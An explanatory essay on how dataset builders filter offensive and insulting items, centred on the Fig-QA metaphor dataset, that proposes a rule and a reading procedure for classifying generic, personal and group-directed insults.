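# Removing offensive and insulting examples from language datasets

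## Offensive examples in language datasets and the case of Fig-QA

A language dataset is a collection of text that researchers assemble to train or test a language model. Each item may be a single sentence, a question with an answer, or a pair of sentences with their interpretations. Among thousands of items there are usually some that demean a group of people, insult someone, or are merely crude, and many dataset builders delete these before release. Usually, someone reads the items and removes those they find unacceptable, often without a written rule. This is judgement-based filtering, and it can leave very little record.

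Fig-QA, a dataset of metaphors and similes from Carnegie Mellon University, is a useful case because its creators were fairly candid about offensive examples. In *Testing the Ability of Language Models to Interpret Figurative Language*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2022) report that they used their own judgement to remove offensive items and knowingly left in one type of insult.

### Test sets and training corpora

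How much an offensive item matters depends largely on how people will use the dataset. Training on a corpus adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts the text, or the labels attached to it, well, so patterns in the text become patterns in the model's output. Researchers keep a test set apart from training and use it to count how many items a finished model answers correctly. The model learns nothing from those items as long as nobody trains on them. An insult in either kind of dataset reaches the people who open the file, but one in a training corpus may also affect what a model later writes for strangers.

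Some test sets include offensive items on purpose. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) is a test set of sentences that people wrote to be biased, and in many cases offensive, to measure how far a model has absorbed stereotypes. A sentence that is reasonable to use for this measurement can still be terrible training data, and *CrowS-Pairs* advises against training a model on its test set under any circumstances.

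Fig-QA includes data for both training and testing, with 8,016 training items, 1,094 development items (for tuning a model before the real test) and 1,146 test items. The *Dataset Card for Fig-QA*, the short description that accompanies the files on the sharing site Hugging Face, also lists the metaphors as possible training data for other tasks, including metaphor generation. A leftover insult would probably spread most through that use, since a model that learns to write similes from Fig-QA learns from whatever similes are in it. For the multilingual successor, Kabra, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding*, released more than 6,300 figurative expressions in seven languages as test sets only. They did this because there were few samples per language, not because of offence, and anyone can still train on the public files.

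### How offensive items get in

Scraping is the obvious way for offensive text to enter a language dataset. Builders of large corpora copy text from the internet in bulk, including its abuse. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) call such material "unsought", because the researchers were after something else, such as a general-purpose language model or a program that labels parts of speech. They call material "sought" when a researcher gathers it on purpose to study hate speech or misinformation. As a scraped corpus grows, it contains more harmful text and becomes too large for any team to read in full. Kirk and colleagues add that unsought harm catches people unprepared, whereas someone compiling a hate speech corpus at least knows what to expect.

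Commissioned text can also contain stereotypes, even though a dataset's builder knows who wrote it and what they were asked for. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote new sentences to go with it. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) examined these sentences using pointwise mutual information, log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]. This statistic compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated, so a high value means a strong association. The researchers concluded that this way of collecting sentences makes the corpus prone to amplifying stereotypes. This makes sense, because people who have to invent something from very little context tend to use the first association that comes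 to mind, which for a kind of person is often a stereotype.

Dataset builders can try to prevent offensive examples through their instructions to contributors. For *Moral Stories* (2020), a collection of short narratives about everyday conduct, the researchers told contributors to avoid offensive and biased language. They describe this as an attempt to minimise such language, which is fair because an instruction alone doesn't show how well people followed it.

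More recently, language models have begun writing part of the data. Crowdworkers and a language model produced *WANLI* (2022) together. Because model-written text can be toxic, the researchers asked annotators to discard anything that someone might perceive as offensive. They conceded that harmful examples, especially ones with subtle biases, may have remained, and they warned against automating the whole process.

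### Why figurative language is especially exposed

The basic reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that figurative language is often emotionally charged and people use it to insult one another. The first claim has decent experimental support. In *Metaphor as a Medium for Emotion*, Mohammad, Shutova and Turney (2016) took 171 sentences with a metaphorical verb and made a literal version of each by changing only the verb. "Life in the camp drained him" became "Life in the camp weakened him". At least ten crowdworkers judged each pair. The metaphorical version was rated more emotional in 143 pairs (83.6%), the literal one in 17 (9.9%), and the two were about equal in 11. When workers judged the sentences one at a time, they found emotion in 136 of the 171 metaphorical sentences and 55 of the literal ones.

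This evidence suggests that an unkind figurative sentence will tend to feel more unkind than a literal statement of the same thing. It doesn't show that any particular share of figurative sentences will be insulting, because emotion can be admiring as easily as cruel, and because the evidence concerns verbs, whereas many Fig-QA items are similes that depend on a noun.

Fig-QA's format routinely produces uncomplimentary sentences about people. Workers had to write metaphors in pairs with opposite meanings, such as "Her commitment is as sturdy as (plywood/oak)". When a pair is about a person's virtue, one of the two sentences has to deny it. Examples include a child with the energy of a sloth and a girl as bubbly as still water. People are also common subjects. When Liu and colleagues sorted the subjects of their sentences by dictionary category to analyse model errors, the two largest categories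 they listed were "adult", with 182 sentences, and "male", with 152. Many other pairs are about things like meteors and mattresses and are inoffensive.

Liu and colleagues also asked the workers for "metaphors that would not appear often in text on the internet". An old insult usually contains a word that a filter can search for, but a newly invented one may not, in which case a reader has to judge whether the sentence is offensive.

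### Who an offensive item can harm

Kirk and colleagues name three groups at risk, and a person may belong to more than one of them.

Their account begins with the people the text describes. A dataset can harm them by piling up negative portrayals of their group or by leaving out the group's ordinary life. Each harm makes the other worse when a group appears rarely and nearly always in an ugly caricature. Deleting a caricature may also remove one of the group's few appearances.

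Offensive examples can also harm the people who collect, clean, label and write about the data. Repeated exposure to abusive text can cause vicarious trauma, and annotators are at particular risk because they must read each item closely. Projects that seek out such text now sometimes take precautions. *HarmPot* (2024), a study of social media posts that might lead to harm offline, barred annotators from reading more than 200 texts a week, arranged counselling, and held a compulsory weekly meeting for venting. It avoided crowdsourcing because it could not have guaranteed these arrangements for anonymous workers. *SURE* (2026), a dataset for AI safety, used crowdworkers through a contractor, which was instructed to warn the workers about harmful content. It also used language models to write part of the data so that people would be exposed to less of this content, though the *WANLI* experience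 suggests that someone still has to check what the models write. A dataset of commissioned similes is unlikely to need measures on this scale, but people still had to read Fig-QA's examples. Liu and colleagues read the submissions, and ten volunteers each answered about 115 test items so that human performance could be compared with that of models.

The third group is the audience, meaning reviewers, readers, and people at a talk. Kirk and colleagues accept that research on harmful text sometimes has to show examples, but they ask authors to justify each one and warn readers before it appears.

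Users of models trained on the data are a fourth group, and Kirk and colleagues provide less evidence about them. They note that harms in a dataset can transfer to models, possibly in unexpected ways, but they explicitly leave such downstream harm outside their scope. For a training set, these users may be by far the largest group, but the effect of any single item on them is also the hardest to trace. A few rude similes among 8,016 training items are also a very different matter from a scraped corpus full of abuse.

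An item may harm only some of the four groups. For example, a simile implying that an unnamed "he" is ugly names no one and disparages no protected group (one that a law or policy shields from discrimination, such as a religious or ethnic group). If this generic insult harms anybody, it is most likely to be a reader who recognises himself in it or a user who later gets something similar from a model.

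### How Liu and colleagues built and filtered Fig-QA

Fig-QA tested whether language models could work out the meaning of an unfamiliar metaphor. Liu and colleagues hired writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only workers in the United States with an approval rating above 98% and more than 1,000 completed tasks. Each worker wrote three pairs of metaphorical sentences at a time, with a literal interpretation of each sentence, and saw three random words as optional inspiration. Workers earned $0.33 a pair, or about $19.80 an hour, based on one author's timing of about a minute a pair.

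Liu and colleagues collected the examples in two stages. The first produced the development set, the test set and 1,458 training items. For the second, which produced the other 6,558 training items, they invited back some workers who had written especially good examples. In the instructions reproduced in their appendix, they ask for rare metaphors that people can still understand easily, but do not ask workers to avoid offence. A button on the task page opened more detailed instructions, which they mention but do not reproduce, and which may have included a request like the one made for *Moral Stories*.

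The workers produced 13,324 sentences with interpretations. Three of the paper's four authors then validated these by hand, each checking roughly a third, spread evenly over the training, development and test portions. They removed 3,068 sentences (23%), leaving 10,256.

The Fig-QA paper gives three grounds for excluding a sentence: it made no sense given its interpretation, grammar or spelling errors made it unintelligible, or it did not follow the format. An appendix repeats the list with examples of each. "He was resourceful like toilet paper" was excluded because it made no sense. A pair comparing a weak attack to a feather and then to a breeze was excluded for its format, since the two halves were supposed to differ in meaning. Offensiveness is not on the list, and none of the examples illustrates it.

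Liu and colleagues discuss the removal of offensive examples only later, in the section on ethics. They write that they took care to remove "any examples that were potentially offensive, especially toward protected groups", and acknowledge that this rested on "our own judgment". They say they kept generically insulting language, such as a metaphor implying that someone is ugly, because it was "not insulting toward any particular individual". At the end of the appendix on invalid examples, they add that they tried to ensure that the final dataset contains "no offensive content".

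These statements seem to conflict, since someone who read only the appendix would expect a file free of insults, while someone who read the ethics section would expect some. They are compatible if "offensive" means roughly "demeaning to a protected group or an identifiable person", but Liu and colleagues never define the word, and their use of "especially" implies that they removed other things as well. The Hugging Face card is the clearest of the three, warning that the metaphors may contain insults or other explicit content and that some potentially offensive material may remain despite removal by hand. The card dates from June 2022, according to the edit history in Hugging Face's *fig-qa* (2022), so people who read dataset cards have had access to this warning almost from the start.

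### What the paper leaves unknown

Liu and colleagues do not report how many items they removed as offensive, and the number cannot be worked out from their published counts. The three portions of the release add up to exactly 10,256, the number left after validation, so no offensive items can have been removed after that count. Any that were removed were either among the 3,068 exclusions, along with nonsensical and misspelled items, or taken out before the count of 13,324.

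Liu and colleagues also don't say whether anyone checked a colleague's share. If each author read a separate third, as the description suggests, then most sentences were kept or removed on one person's judgment, errors included. Elsewhere in the paper, three authors judged whether interpretations by the model GPT-3 were correct, and their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Liu and colleagues called this moderate and attributed it to differing standards of correctness. They give no such figure for offensiveness, where standards could easily differ at least as much.

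None of this broke a norm of the field. The ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which the programme chairs of Fig-QA's conference helped to write, includes a question about how authors checked for offensive content, for instance with a script or by hand on a sample. "By hand, using our own judgment" is an answer to that question. According to the checklist, offensive content is not always bad, and the guidance on this item contains no request for a count or a second reader. Kabra and colleagues went somewhat further in the successor dataset by listing "offensive" as a ground for rejection, alongside incoherence and wrong format, and by having separate workers fluent in each language do the validation, but they don't report the number of rejections either.

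The most consequential gap is that Liu and colleagues do not publish a written rule for judging doubtful similes, or say whether one existed. Someone who finds a nasty comparison in Fig-QA today therefore can't tell whether an author read it and decided it was generic, or missed it.

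## Writing the removal rule for insults to persons, groups and no one in particular

Two careful people trying to remove "anything offensive" from a dataset will probably remove different things, because the word covers swearing, cruelty, prejudice and bad taste. Researchers who label abusive posts online had this problem early. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding Abuse* that some messages count as hate speech under one team's guidelines but as merely derogatory or offensive under those of two other teams. They argue that most differences between kinds of abuse depend on who the target is and how openly the writer attacks them. Although they wanted to detect abuse rather than clean a dataset, both distinctions are useful for writing a removal rule.

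### Identifying the target

Waseem and colleagues distinguish directed abuse, which targets a specific person or entity, from generalized abuse, which targets a whole category of people, such as an ethnic group. They also distinguish explicit abuse, which is unmistakable, for instance because it contains a slur, from implicit abuse, which relies on sarcasm, ambiguity or a code word. One of their implicit examples sarcastically praises someone's "breathtaking" intelligence in response to a beauty contestant's poor answer.

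A removal rule should state that it covers both explicit and implicit abuse, because the difference mostly affects how hard an item is to spot. An implied insult to a religious group is no more acceptable than an open one. The target of the abuse is a better basis for deciding what to remove. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets for training abuse detectors and describe the split between person-directed and group-directed abuse as the field's best-established distinction. They add a category for incivility, which concerns tone rather than substance and usually involves obscene or profane words. "This soup is damn good" contains a swear word but insults nobody, so a dataset builder who also wants to remove crude language should write a separate rule for it.

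Vidgen and Derczynski also note that female politicians may receive more personal abuse than other politicians because they are women, even when the abuse never mentions their sex. Someone judging a single sentence can't see that motive, so the rule has to go by what the sentence attacks.

The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) turns these distinctions into a sequence of decisions. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, had crowdworkers label 14,100 English tweets at three levels:

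- At level A, the worker decides whether the tweet is offensive, which includes swearing.
- At level B, the worker decides whether an offensive tweet contains a targeted insult or threat, or only untargeted swearing.
- At level C, the worker classes the target as an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or an event.

Of the 4,640 offensive tweets, 2,507 (54%) targeted an individual, 1,152 (25%) a group and 430 (9%) something else, while 551 (12%) had no target.

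This works reasonably well on Twitter, where "he" usually refers to somebody, but less well on an invented simile like those Liu and colleagues kept in Fig-QA, such as "He has a face like a dropped pie." For Waseem and colleagues, a pronoun is enough to make abuse directed, so they would presumably class the simile as an attack on an individual. Zampieri and colleagues define an individual target as a famous person, a named person, or an unnamed participant in the conversation, and the simile isn't part of a conversation. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a later competition that used the same three levels, allows the individual to be implicit, which also favours the "individual" label. The "untargeted" label doesn't fit because it is for swearing.

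*Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) would lead to a different answer. Its taxonomy, built from the labels of 18 existing datasets, requires an individual target to be clearly identifiable by name, username or position, so the man with the face like a pie is not an individual target. He isn't a group either, although the taxonomy counts any people who share a characteristic as a group, including a profession or an ideology.

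The published schemes disagree about the kind of sentence Liu and colleagues had to judge. The stricter definition seems right for commissioned sentences, in which "he" normally refers to no real person. In scraped text, "he" may be a real person named in the previous sentence, so a reader should check the context before deciding that the insult has no victim.

Waseem and colleagues suggest that it is easier to tell whether a statement is abusive when the victim is known. They cite 93% agreement between annotators in work on cyberbullying. For harassment, offensive language and hate speech, they cite values of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 on kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Their suggestion is plausible, but the 93% appears to be a raw percentage with no correction for chance, so comparing it with the kappa values provides only weak evidence.

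### Slurs and all-purpose insults

Slurs should count against an item almost regardless of the target. In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, the philosophers Stojnić and Lepore (2025) describe slurs as expressions that denigrate people purely for belonging to a group, and regard slurring someone as more serious than merely insulting them. *Mean and Nasty Talk*, another philosophical paper on slurs, contrasts them with all-purpose insults like "jerk" and "creep", which people use for an individual's behaviour, personality or looks. A group slur applies to every member of a category, even when the speaker directs it at one person.

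This difference affects which sentences to remove from a dataset built from opposites. Saying that Steve is not a jerk is mildly complimentary to him, but negating a slur doesn't remove the offense. Stojnić and Lepore, who use a fictional slur from the Harry Potter books to avoid printing a real one, argue that a slur still offends when the speaker denies that it applies, reports what somebody else called the target, or merely quotes the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* draws the same contrast between slurs and ordinary insults under negation. The sentences in a Fig-QA pair have opposite meanings, so an ordinary insult may affect only one of them and the complimentary one could stay, but a slur would make both offensive.

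Philosophers disagree about why slurs sting. Stojnić and Lepore reject the common view that the sting is part of a slur's meaning, partly because a speaker can consistently use the slur while denying any particular bad claim about the group. A dataset builder doesn't have to settle this, because both sides agree that slurs sting.

Whether anyone would take offence is a poor test for a removal rule. According to the *Pejorative Language* entry, insulting someone means causing them to feel offended, whereas a slur can derogate a group when no member is there to hear it. Mühlebach (2023) argues in *A non-ideal approach to slurs* that people sometimes take offence at what is harmless and accept what is demeaning. Some communities take offence at a gay couple's affection in public, and English speakers long treated a certain term for Chinese men as acceptable although its ordinary use was demeaning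 all along. Mühlebach proposes considering instead whether using a term helps to maintain the oppression of a group.

A list of slurs is not enough either. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Language, Power, and Privilege* points out that people can express racism without a slur, and that this is terrible too, although a slur adds a visceral harm of its own. Some words are also hard to sort into insults to persons and insults to groups. *Mean and Nasty Talk* places "hag" with "jerk" and "creep", as a word about an individual's personal traits. But it is hard to call a man or a twenty-year-old woman a hag, because the insult depends on sex and age as well as looks. Mühlebach discusses a similar problem with sexist words that speakers apply only to women who break some norm of sexual behaviour. Such a word doesn't directly insult every woman, yet it would make little sense without a special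 standard for women. A reader should therefore consider whether the insult depends on a trait such as sex or age, which is easier to answer than whether it covers the whole group.

### Two tests and four kinds of insult

A workable rule needs an identification test (can a reader tell which real person the item insults?) and a trait test (does it demean people for a protected trait?). All four combinations of answers occur. *Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) divides hate speech on Twitter into attacks on individuals and attacks on groups, and both kinds involve protected traits. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) notes that a personal attack may have nothing to do with the target's identity. The examples below are invented, and Councillor Dunn stands for a real politician.

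| | Protected trait attacked | No protected trait attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifiable person** | "Councillor Dunn is deaf, and about as useful in a meeting as a doorpost." Remove. | "Councillor Dunn has a face like a dropped pie." Remove. |
| **No identifiable person** | "Old people drive like parked cars." Remove, if age is on the list of protected traits. | "He has a face like a dropped pie." Keep, and record it as a generic insult. |

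Removing the insult to Dunn's face is a fairly easy decision, because a dataset about figurative language gains nothing from using a real person's name. A builder might want an exception for criticism of what public figures do in office. Insults to works, events and organisations are a different case. In one Fig-QA pair, a construction project is as disastrous as either the 1981 musical *Cats* or the 2019 film of it. That is rude about one of them, but Zampieri and colleagues would class the target as "other", and neither test gives a reason to remove it.

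The trait test has to cover both halves of a comparison. "He throws like a girl" insults an unnamed boy or man, but it also demeans girls by making them the standard of bad throwing, so it belongs in the same cell as the example about old drivers. A reader who considered only the boy or man would class it as a generic insult.

Fig-QA's stated reason for keeping a metaphor that implies someone is ugly is that it insults no particular individual. This applies the identification test alone. The test gives the right result for the unnamed man with the face like a pie, but it would also allow "Old people drive like parked cars" and much worse statements about ethnic or religious groups. These don't insult a particular individual either, and the most sweeping insults to groups often name nobody.

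Liu and colleagues took particular care over protected groups, so they must also have been applying something like the trait test, and it would be unfair to conclude that they kept such items. But they gave only half of their reason for keeping the ugly metaphor. The full reason would be that it insults no identifiable person and attacks no protected trait, and the second half is true only on some lists of protected traits.

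### Whether to keep generic insults

The simplest argument for keeping generic insults is that they have no victim. They are also part of ordinary language, and a model trained without unkind similes will be worse at explaining them to English learners or recognizing them in messages.

A stronger argument in the case of a dataset like Fig-QA is that insults are part of what it tests. Liu and colleagues found that many of the errors by both people and models involved "sarcastic" metaphors, such as "the girl was as bubbly as still water". Anyone who just associates "bubbly" with liveliness will misread this sentence, which is also a mild insult. If a strict rule removed most sentences of this kind, scores might well go up without any model understanding figurative language any better.

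Some insults are also fair criticism. Mühlebach defends a crude word for people who exploit a position of power, arguing that a friend who advises against hiring such people gives good advice. "He treats his staff like furniture" is a more polite example. A builder who removed every unflattering sentence about a person would lose much of the language people use to object to bad behaviour.

An insult without a named victim can still reinforce contempt for people who share the trait it mocks. Looks are a common basis for hostility towards whole groups. ElSherief and colleagues describe an earlier study of online hate that searched for sentences declaring hatred of a group. Physical characteristics were among the main grounds, alongside ethnicity, behaviour, sexual orientation, class and gender. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues quote a definition of abusive language that includes insults based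 on a person's appearance. One simile about weight probably has very little effect, but a few hundred in the training data of a model that writes similes might lead it to joke about fatness routinely.

Insults about intelligence are the hardest to classify, because they overlap with insults about disability. *Slurring Words*, a philosophy paper, gives "moron" as an example of a pejorative that does not slur a group, since someone who uses it needn't be slurring every mentally disabled person. This seems right about what most speakers intend. However, the *Pejorative Language* entry says the word both ascribes low intelligence to someone and judges them negatively for it. Psychologists also once used it as a clinical label. It is difficult to treat low intelligence as contemptible in one person without some of the contempt extending to people with intellectual disabilities.

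The data in *Hate Lingo* also suggest that people readily use disability terms as personal insults. ElSherief and colleagues started with seven English terms for disability and 427 for ethnicity from Hatebase, an online database of hate terms, and dropped those that were too ambiguous. The disability terms produced 8,059 hateful tweets and the ethnic terms only 2,083. Every tweet mentioned another user and contained a word like "you" or "your", so the writers seem to have been insulting individuals. The counts don't show whether any of those individuals were disabled, and they depend on which terms were kept. Still, a rule that treated all insults to individuals as merely personal would not account for these words' reference to disability.

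On balance, keeping generic insults in a test set seems better than removing them, provided that the trait test catches those that draw on disability or illness. "He has the memory of a goldfish" can stay, but "He has the memory of a dementia patient" should go, even though "he" refers to no one in particular and many people would call it the same joke. Because a model can learn insults from its training data, a builder could reasonably remove all those about looks and weight from the training portion and keep them in the test set.

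### Choosing the list of protected traits

Both cells in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table depend on which traits count as protected. Laws can supply a list, but they differ a good deal, even within one country.

French discrimination law has one of the longer lists of grounds. *Article 225-1 du Code pénal*, from OPPBTP, the French construction industry's accident-prevention body, sets out some twenty, including physical appearance, state of health, disability, age, surname, place of residence and vulnerability due to economic circumstances. Physical appearance and disability are separate entries, so an insult about looks involves a listed trait even if it has nothing to do with a medical condition. Under this list, "He has a face like a dropped pie" moves into the left-hand column and no longer counts as generic.

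However, the French list was written for acts of discrimination, such as refusing someone a job, and not for sentences in a dataset. The wording reproduced in an amendment from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, defines discrimination as a distinction made between people on one of the listed grounds, and the OPPBTP summary describes it as unfavourable treatment. French law on insults covers fewer grounds. A teaching document from the Académie de Versailles, a regional education authority, describes heavier penalties for public insults that are sexist, racist, homophobic, transphobic or hostile to disabled people, and does not include appearance among these grounds. Légifrance's *Loi n° 90-615 du 13 juillet 1990* (1990), an act against racism, antisemitism and xenophobia, has an even shorter list in its first article, which prohibits discrimination based on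 ethnicity, nation, race or religion. A builder who decides to "follow French law" therefore still has to choose one of these lists.

The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, and sex, but not appearance. However, under Schedule 1, a severe disfigurement counts as having a substantial adverse effect on a person's day-to-day activities, which is one of the requirements for a disability. The Act's list could therefore cover a simile that mocks a badly scarred face, but not one about a plain face. This is a good distinction for a dataset to use too, since a reader can usually tell the two apart.

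Social media companies offer a closer comparison, because their rules are about what people write. Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, which took that name in January 2025, covers attacks on people for protected characteristics such as race, religion, caste, disability and serious disease. Its Bullying and Harassment policy covers attacks on individuals whether or not such a characteristic is involved, and protects private people more than public figures. The two policies correspond roughly to the trait test and the identification test. The harassment policy would cover an insult to a private person's looks, but ordinarily neither policy would cover the same insult to an imaginary "he".

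The table compares these lists on the three traits that cause most of the difficulty in writing the rule. It also includes *Hate Lingo*'s definition of hate speech, which ElSherief and colleagues based partly on Facebook's and Twitter's 2016 rules.

| List | Age | Physical appearance | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| French discrimination law, as listed by OPPBTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| French law on aggravated insult, as described by the Académie de Versailles | No | No | Yes |
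| French act of 1990 against racism | No | No | No |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Yes | Only severe disfigurement, through disability | Yes |
| Meta's Hateful Conduct policy (2025) | Only combined with another listed trait | No | Yes |
| Hate speech as defined by ElSherief and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

The label for the joke about old drivers depends on the choice of list nearly as much as the label for the joke about the ugly face. The joke is group derogation under the British list and a generic insult about an unprotected group under the platform lists. Neither answer is a mistake, but two readers using different lists would always disagree about it.

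Even an agreed list leaves some room for interpretation. A bill in the Assemblée nationale proposed to specify that physical appearance includes the cut, colour, length and texture of a person's hair, presumably because not everyone agreed that it did. A builder who lists "appearance" should likewise add a sentence about hair, weight and clothing.

The builder also has to decide whether to protect a trait or only the groups that suffer because of it. Legal lists generally protect traits, so "sex" covers men as well as women, and a rule based on such a list would remove "Men listen like furniture." Mühlebach would focus on groups that face oppression, and the eCampusOntario chapter treats a power imbalance as a crucial component of a slur. On their view, the joke about men is much less serious, and they are probably right about the relative harm. But protecting the trait is more practical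 for a removal rule, because readers don't have to agree about which groups are oppressed to judge a simile. The rule will also remove some fairly harmless jokes.

A list based on traits also shouldn't grow to cover every group. The Fig-QA sentence "He hustles like he's a billionaire's son" means that he doesn't hustle at all. Billionaires' sons share a characteristic, so they could be a group under Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues' broad definition, but none of the lists above includes being rich. The French list does include economic vulnerability, so the same kind of joke about the children of poor families would fail the trait test under that list.

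### A rule in words

For a dataset of commissioned similes, the rule could read as follows:

> 1. Remove an item if it insults a real person whom a reader could identify by name, username, position or context.
> 2. Remove an item if it demeans people for a trait on the attached list, even if it names nobody, only implies the insult, or mentions those people only to compare someone else to them.
> 3. Remove an item if it contains a slur for a group defined by a listed trait, even in a denial or a quotation.
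> 4. Keep other insults and mark them "generic". If unsure, mark the item "unsure" and note why.

The third clause deliberately has no exception for reclaimed slurs. Members of a group sometimes use these among themselves, and Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues class such uses as non-abusive. But a reader usually can't tell who wrote an anonymous simile, and a test of figurative language can do without slurs. Someone building a dataset from social media posts would lose more from this clause and should probably soften it.

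The fourth clause doesn't clean the dataset, but its marks would let later users tell a deliberate decision from an oversight, which Fig-QA's users can't do.

Adding a clause for every awkward simile would make the rule more complex, and Vidgen and Derczynski warn that a complex scheme may not produce better data if annotators can't apply it consistently. The evidence on detailed instructions is mixed. Waseem and colleagues cite one team that argues they help annotators make subtle distinctions, and another that found no improvement in the reliability of non-experts. A few worked examples for each clause, including some items that readers should keep, might help more than another page of definitions.

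The only way to find out whether two people can apply the rule is to have them try it. Zampieri and colleagues did this for OLID with six experts and 300 tweets before giving the task to crowdworkers. Five annotators had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83 on whether 21 of those tweets were offensive. In the full dataset, the first two crowdworkers gave the same labels at all three levels only about 60% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the second also requires agreement on the type and target of the insult. But they are a reason to test the whole rule with the people who will use it, and to include plenty of sentences about an unnamed "he" in the test.

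## Judging whether a figurative sentence is an insult

Readers have to understand a sentence before they can apply a removal rule to it, and they may disagree about what a simile means. "He has a face like a dropped pie" contains no rude word, so the reader has to infer that a dropped pie is a mess, that the writer thinks the face is one too, and that the man would probably not like to hear it. People make these inferences so quickly that they rarely notice them, which causes mistakes when the sentence is ironic or insults someone other than the person described.

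### A reading procedure

A comparison has a topic, the thing it describes, and a vehicle, the thing it compares the topic to. In "You are as smart as a toad", an example that Wiegand, Geulig and Ruppenhofer (2021) use in *Implicitly Abusive Comparisons*, the topic is "you", the vehicle is a toad, and the property linking them is smartness. A simile often states the property, while a metaphor like Fig-QA's "His temper was a marshmallow" leaves the reader to supply it. A reader can then judge the sentence in four steps:

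1. Name the topic and the vehicle.
2. Write down, in literal words, the property that the sentence gives the topic.
3. Decide whether that property demeans the topic.
4. Consider who else has the property, and who or what the vehicle is. If either leads to a group with a protected trait, decide whether the sentence demeans that group.

The second step has a precedent in research on hate speech. *Latent Hatred*, a collection of tweets from American extremist accounts, includes 6,346 tweets with implicit hate. According to *When to Invoke* (2026), each one comes with a written statement of what it implies. Fig-QA similarly includes literal interpretations written by its workers. But an interpretation may cover only part of the meaning. Liu and colleagues point out, for instance, that saying a man hustles "like he's a billionaire's son" could mean either that he doesn't hustle at all or that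 he makes money through his father's contacts. It is therefore safer for readers to write down the property themselves before reading the worker's interpretation.

Another Fig-QA sentence, "The child has the energy of a sloth", shows why the wording of the property matters. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 complete an explanation of this sentence, it produced "he is lazy". This adds a sex and a fault, since a child with little energy may just be tired. The sentence is barely an insult if the property is "has little energy" and a mild one if it is "lazy". Children with a chronic illness may also have little energy, but the sentence doesn't compare the child to them, so it is at most a generic insult.

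"The villain is as beautiful as the Joker" is a little harder to judge. Few people consider the Joker, Batman's clown-faced enemy, beautiful, so the sentence implies that the villain is ugly. GPT-3's completion, "he's not", fits this reading. The villain is presumably fictional, so the sentence insults no identifiable person. But in the 2008 film *The Dark Knight* the Joker has scarred cheeks, and a reader who pictures him that way may take the sentence as a joke about disfigurement, which can count as a disability under British law. Since the sentence doesn't mention scars, it seems reasonable to keep it as a generic insult and note the doubt.

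A figurative sentence can insult its topic (the thing described), its vehicle (the thing the topic is compared to), or both. "He throws like a girl" insults both. The invented sentence "The lecture was as lively as a retirement home" insults only the vehicle, because a lecture has no feelings. The joke relies on the audience agreeing that old people are dull, so it is group derogation if age is on the list of protected characteristics.

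The fourth step applies only to vehicles that are people or stand for people. One study of animal metaphors on a Chinese political forum is titled *‘Please don’t insult Dog. He is a loyal friend!’*, but an insult to dogs doesn't count in this step because dogs aren't on any list of protected traits.

Some written rules cover only one half of the comparison. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) includes a template for dehumanizing language with one slot for a protected group and another for a subhuman reference, such as an animal or a disease. It sensibly lists literal sentences that don't count, such as "Rats spread disease." But it requires the group to be the topic, so it would miss the retirement home example.

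### Comparisons without an abusive word

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because a negative comparison is not necessarily an insult. Wiegand and colleagues studied this problem using comparisons that contain no abusive words. Abuse without such words is common. In one dataset, Yin and Zubiaga (2022, *Hidden behind the obvious*) found no listed slur or profanity in 2,163 of the 2,927 abusive posts.

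Wiegand and colleagues had 98 crowdworkers invent comparisons by completing patterns such as "Your face is like". Some wrote insults, while others wrote negative but non-abusive comparisons for a given situation, such as noticing that a colleague had a severe cold. Five new workers then judged each comparison without seeing the situation, and the majority decided its label. The researchers also dropped patterns that strongly predicted the label. For example, 78% of the comparisons starting "You are as useful as" were abusive, so a program could have done well by recognising the opening. The final dataset had 500 abusive and 500 non-abusive comparisons.

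The most helpful distinction is between judging a person and describing their state. "You look like an overfed cat" criticises someone's appearance and counted as abuse, while "You look like a shocked cat" only describes someone's shock. Of the 86 comparisons that described a state of mind or suffering, 79% were non-abusive. Comparisons to something that contradicts the stated property, such as "as thin as an elephant", were abusive 69% of the time, and comparisons that involved taboo subjects, such as disease or bodily organs, were abusive 74% of the time. Chance was 50% in each case.

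Checking whether a comparison was figurative was a less reliable way to identify abuse. About 31 of the 109 literal comparisons were abusive, including "You talk like someone who is just learning to read." *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces a procedure linguists use to identify metaphors, which compares a word's meaning in the sentence with its more basic, concrete meaning. Someone cleaning a dataset can usually skip this procedure, because a comparison can be insulting whether or not it is figurative.

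The task was hard even for people. One rater's judgements, compared with the final labels, had an F1 score of 77.6 out of 100, a measure that accounts for both missed items and false alarms. The best program scored 72.9. The vehicle carries most of the information but not all of it, since a program given only the vehicles scored 67.0 and one given only the patterns scored 53.4, barely above chance.

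These results probably make insults in Fig-QA look easier to judge than they are. Every comparison in the study was about "you", so there was always a person to offend. The researchers also discarded comparisons without a majority judgment, but a dataset builder has to decide about those too.

### Animals and other dehumanizing vehicles

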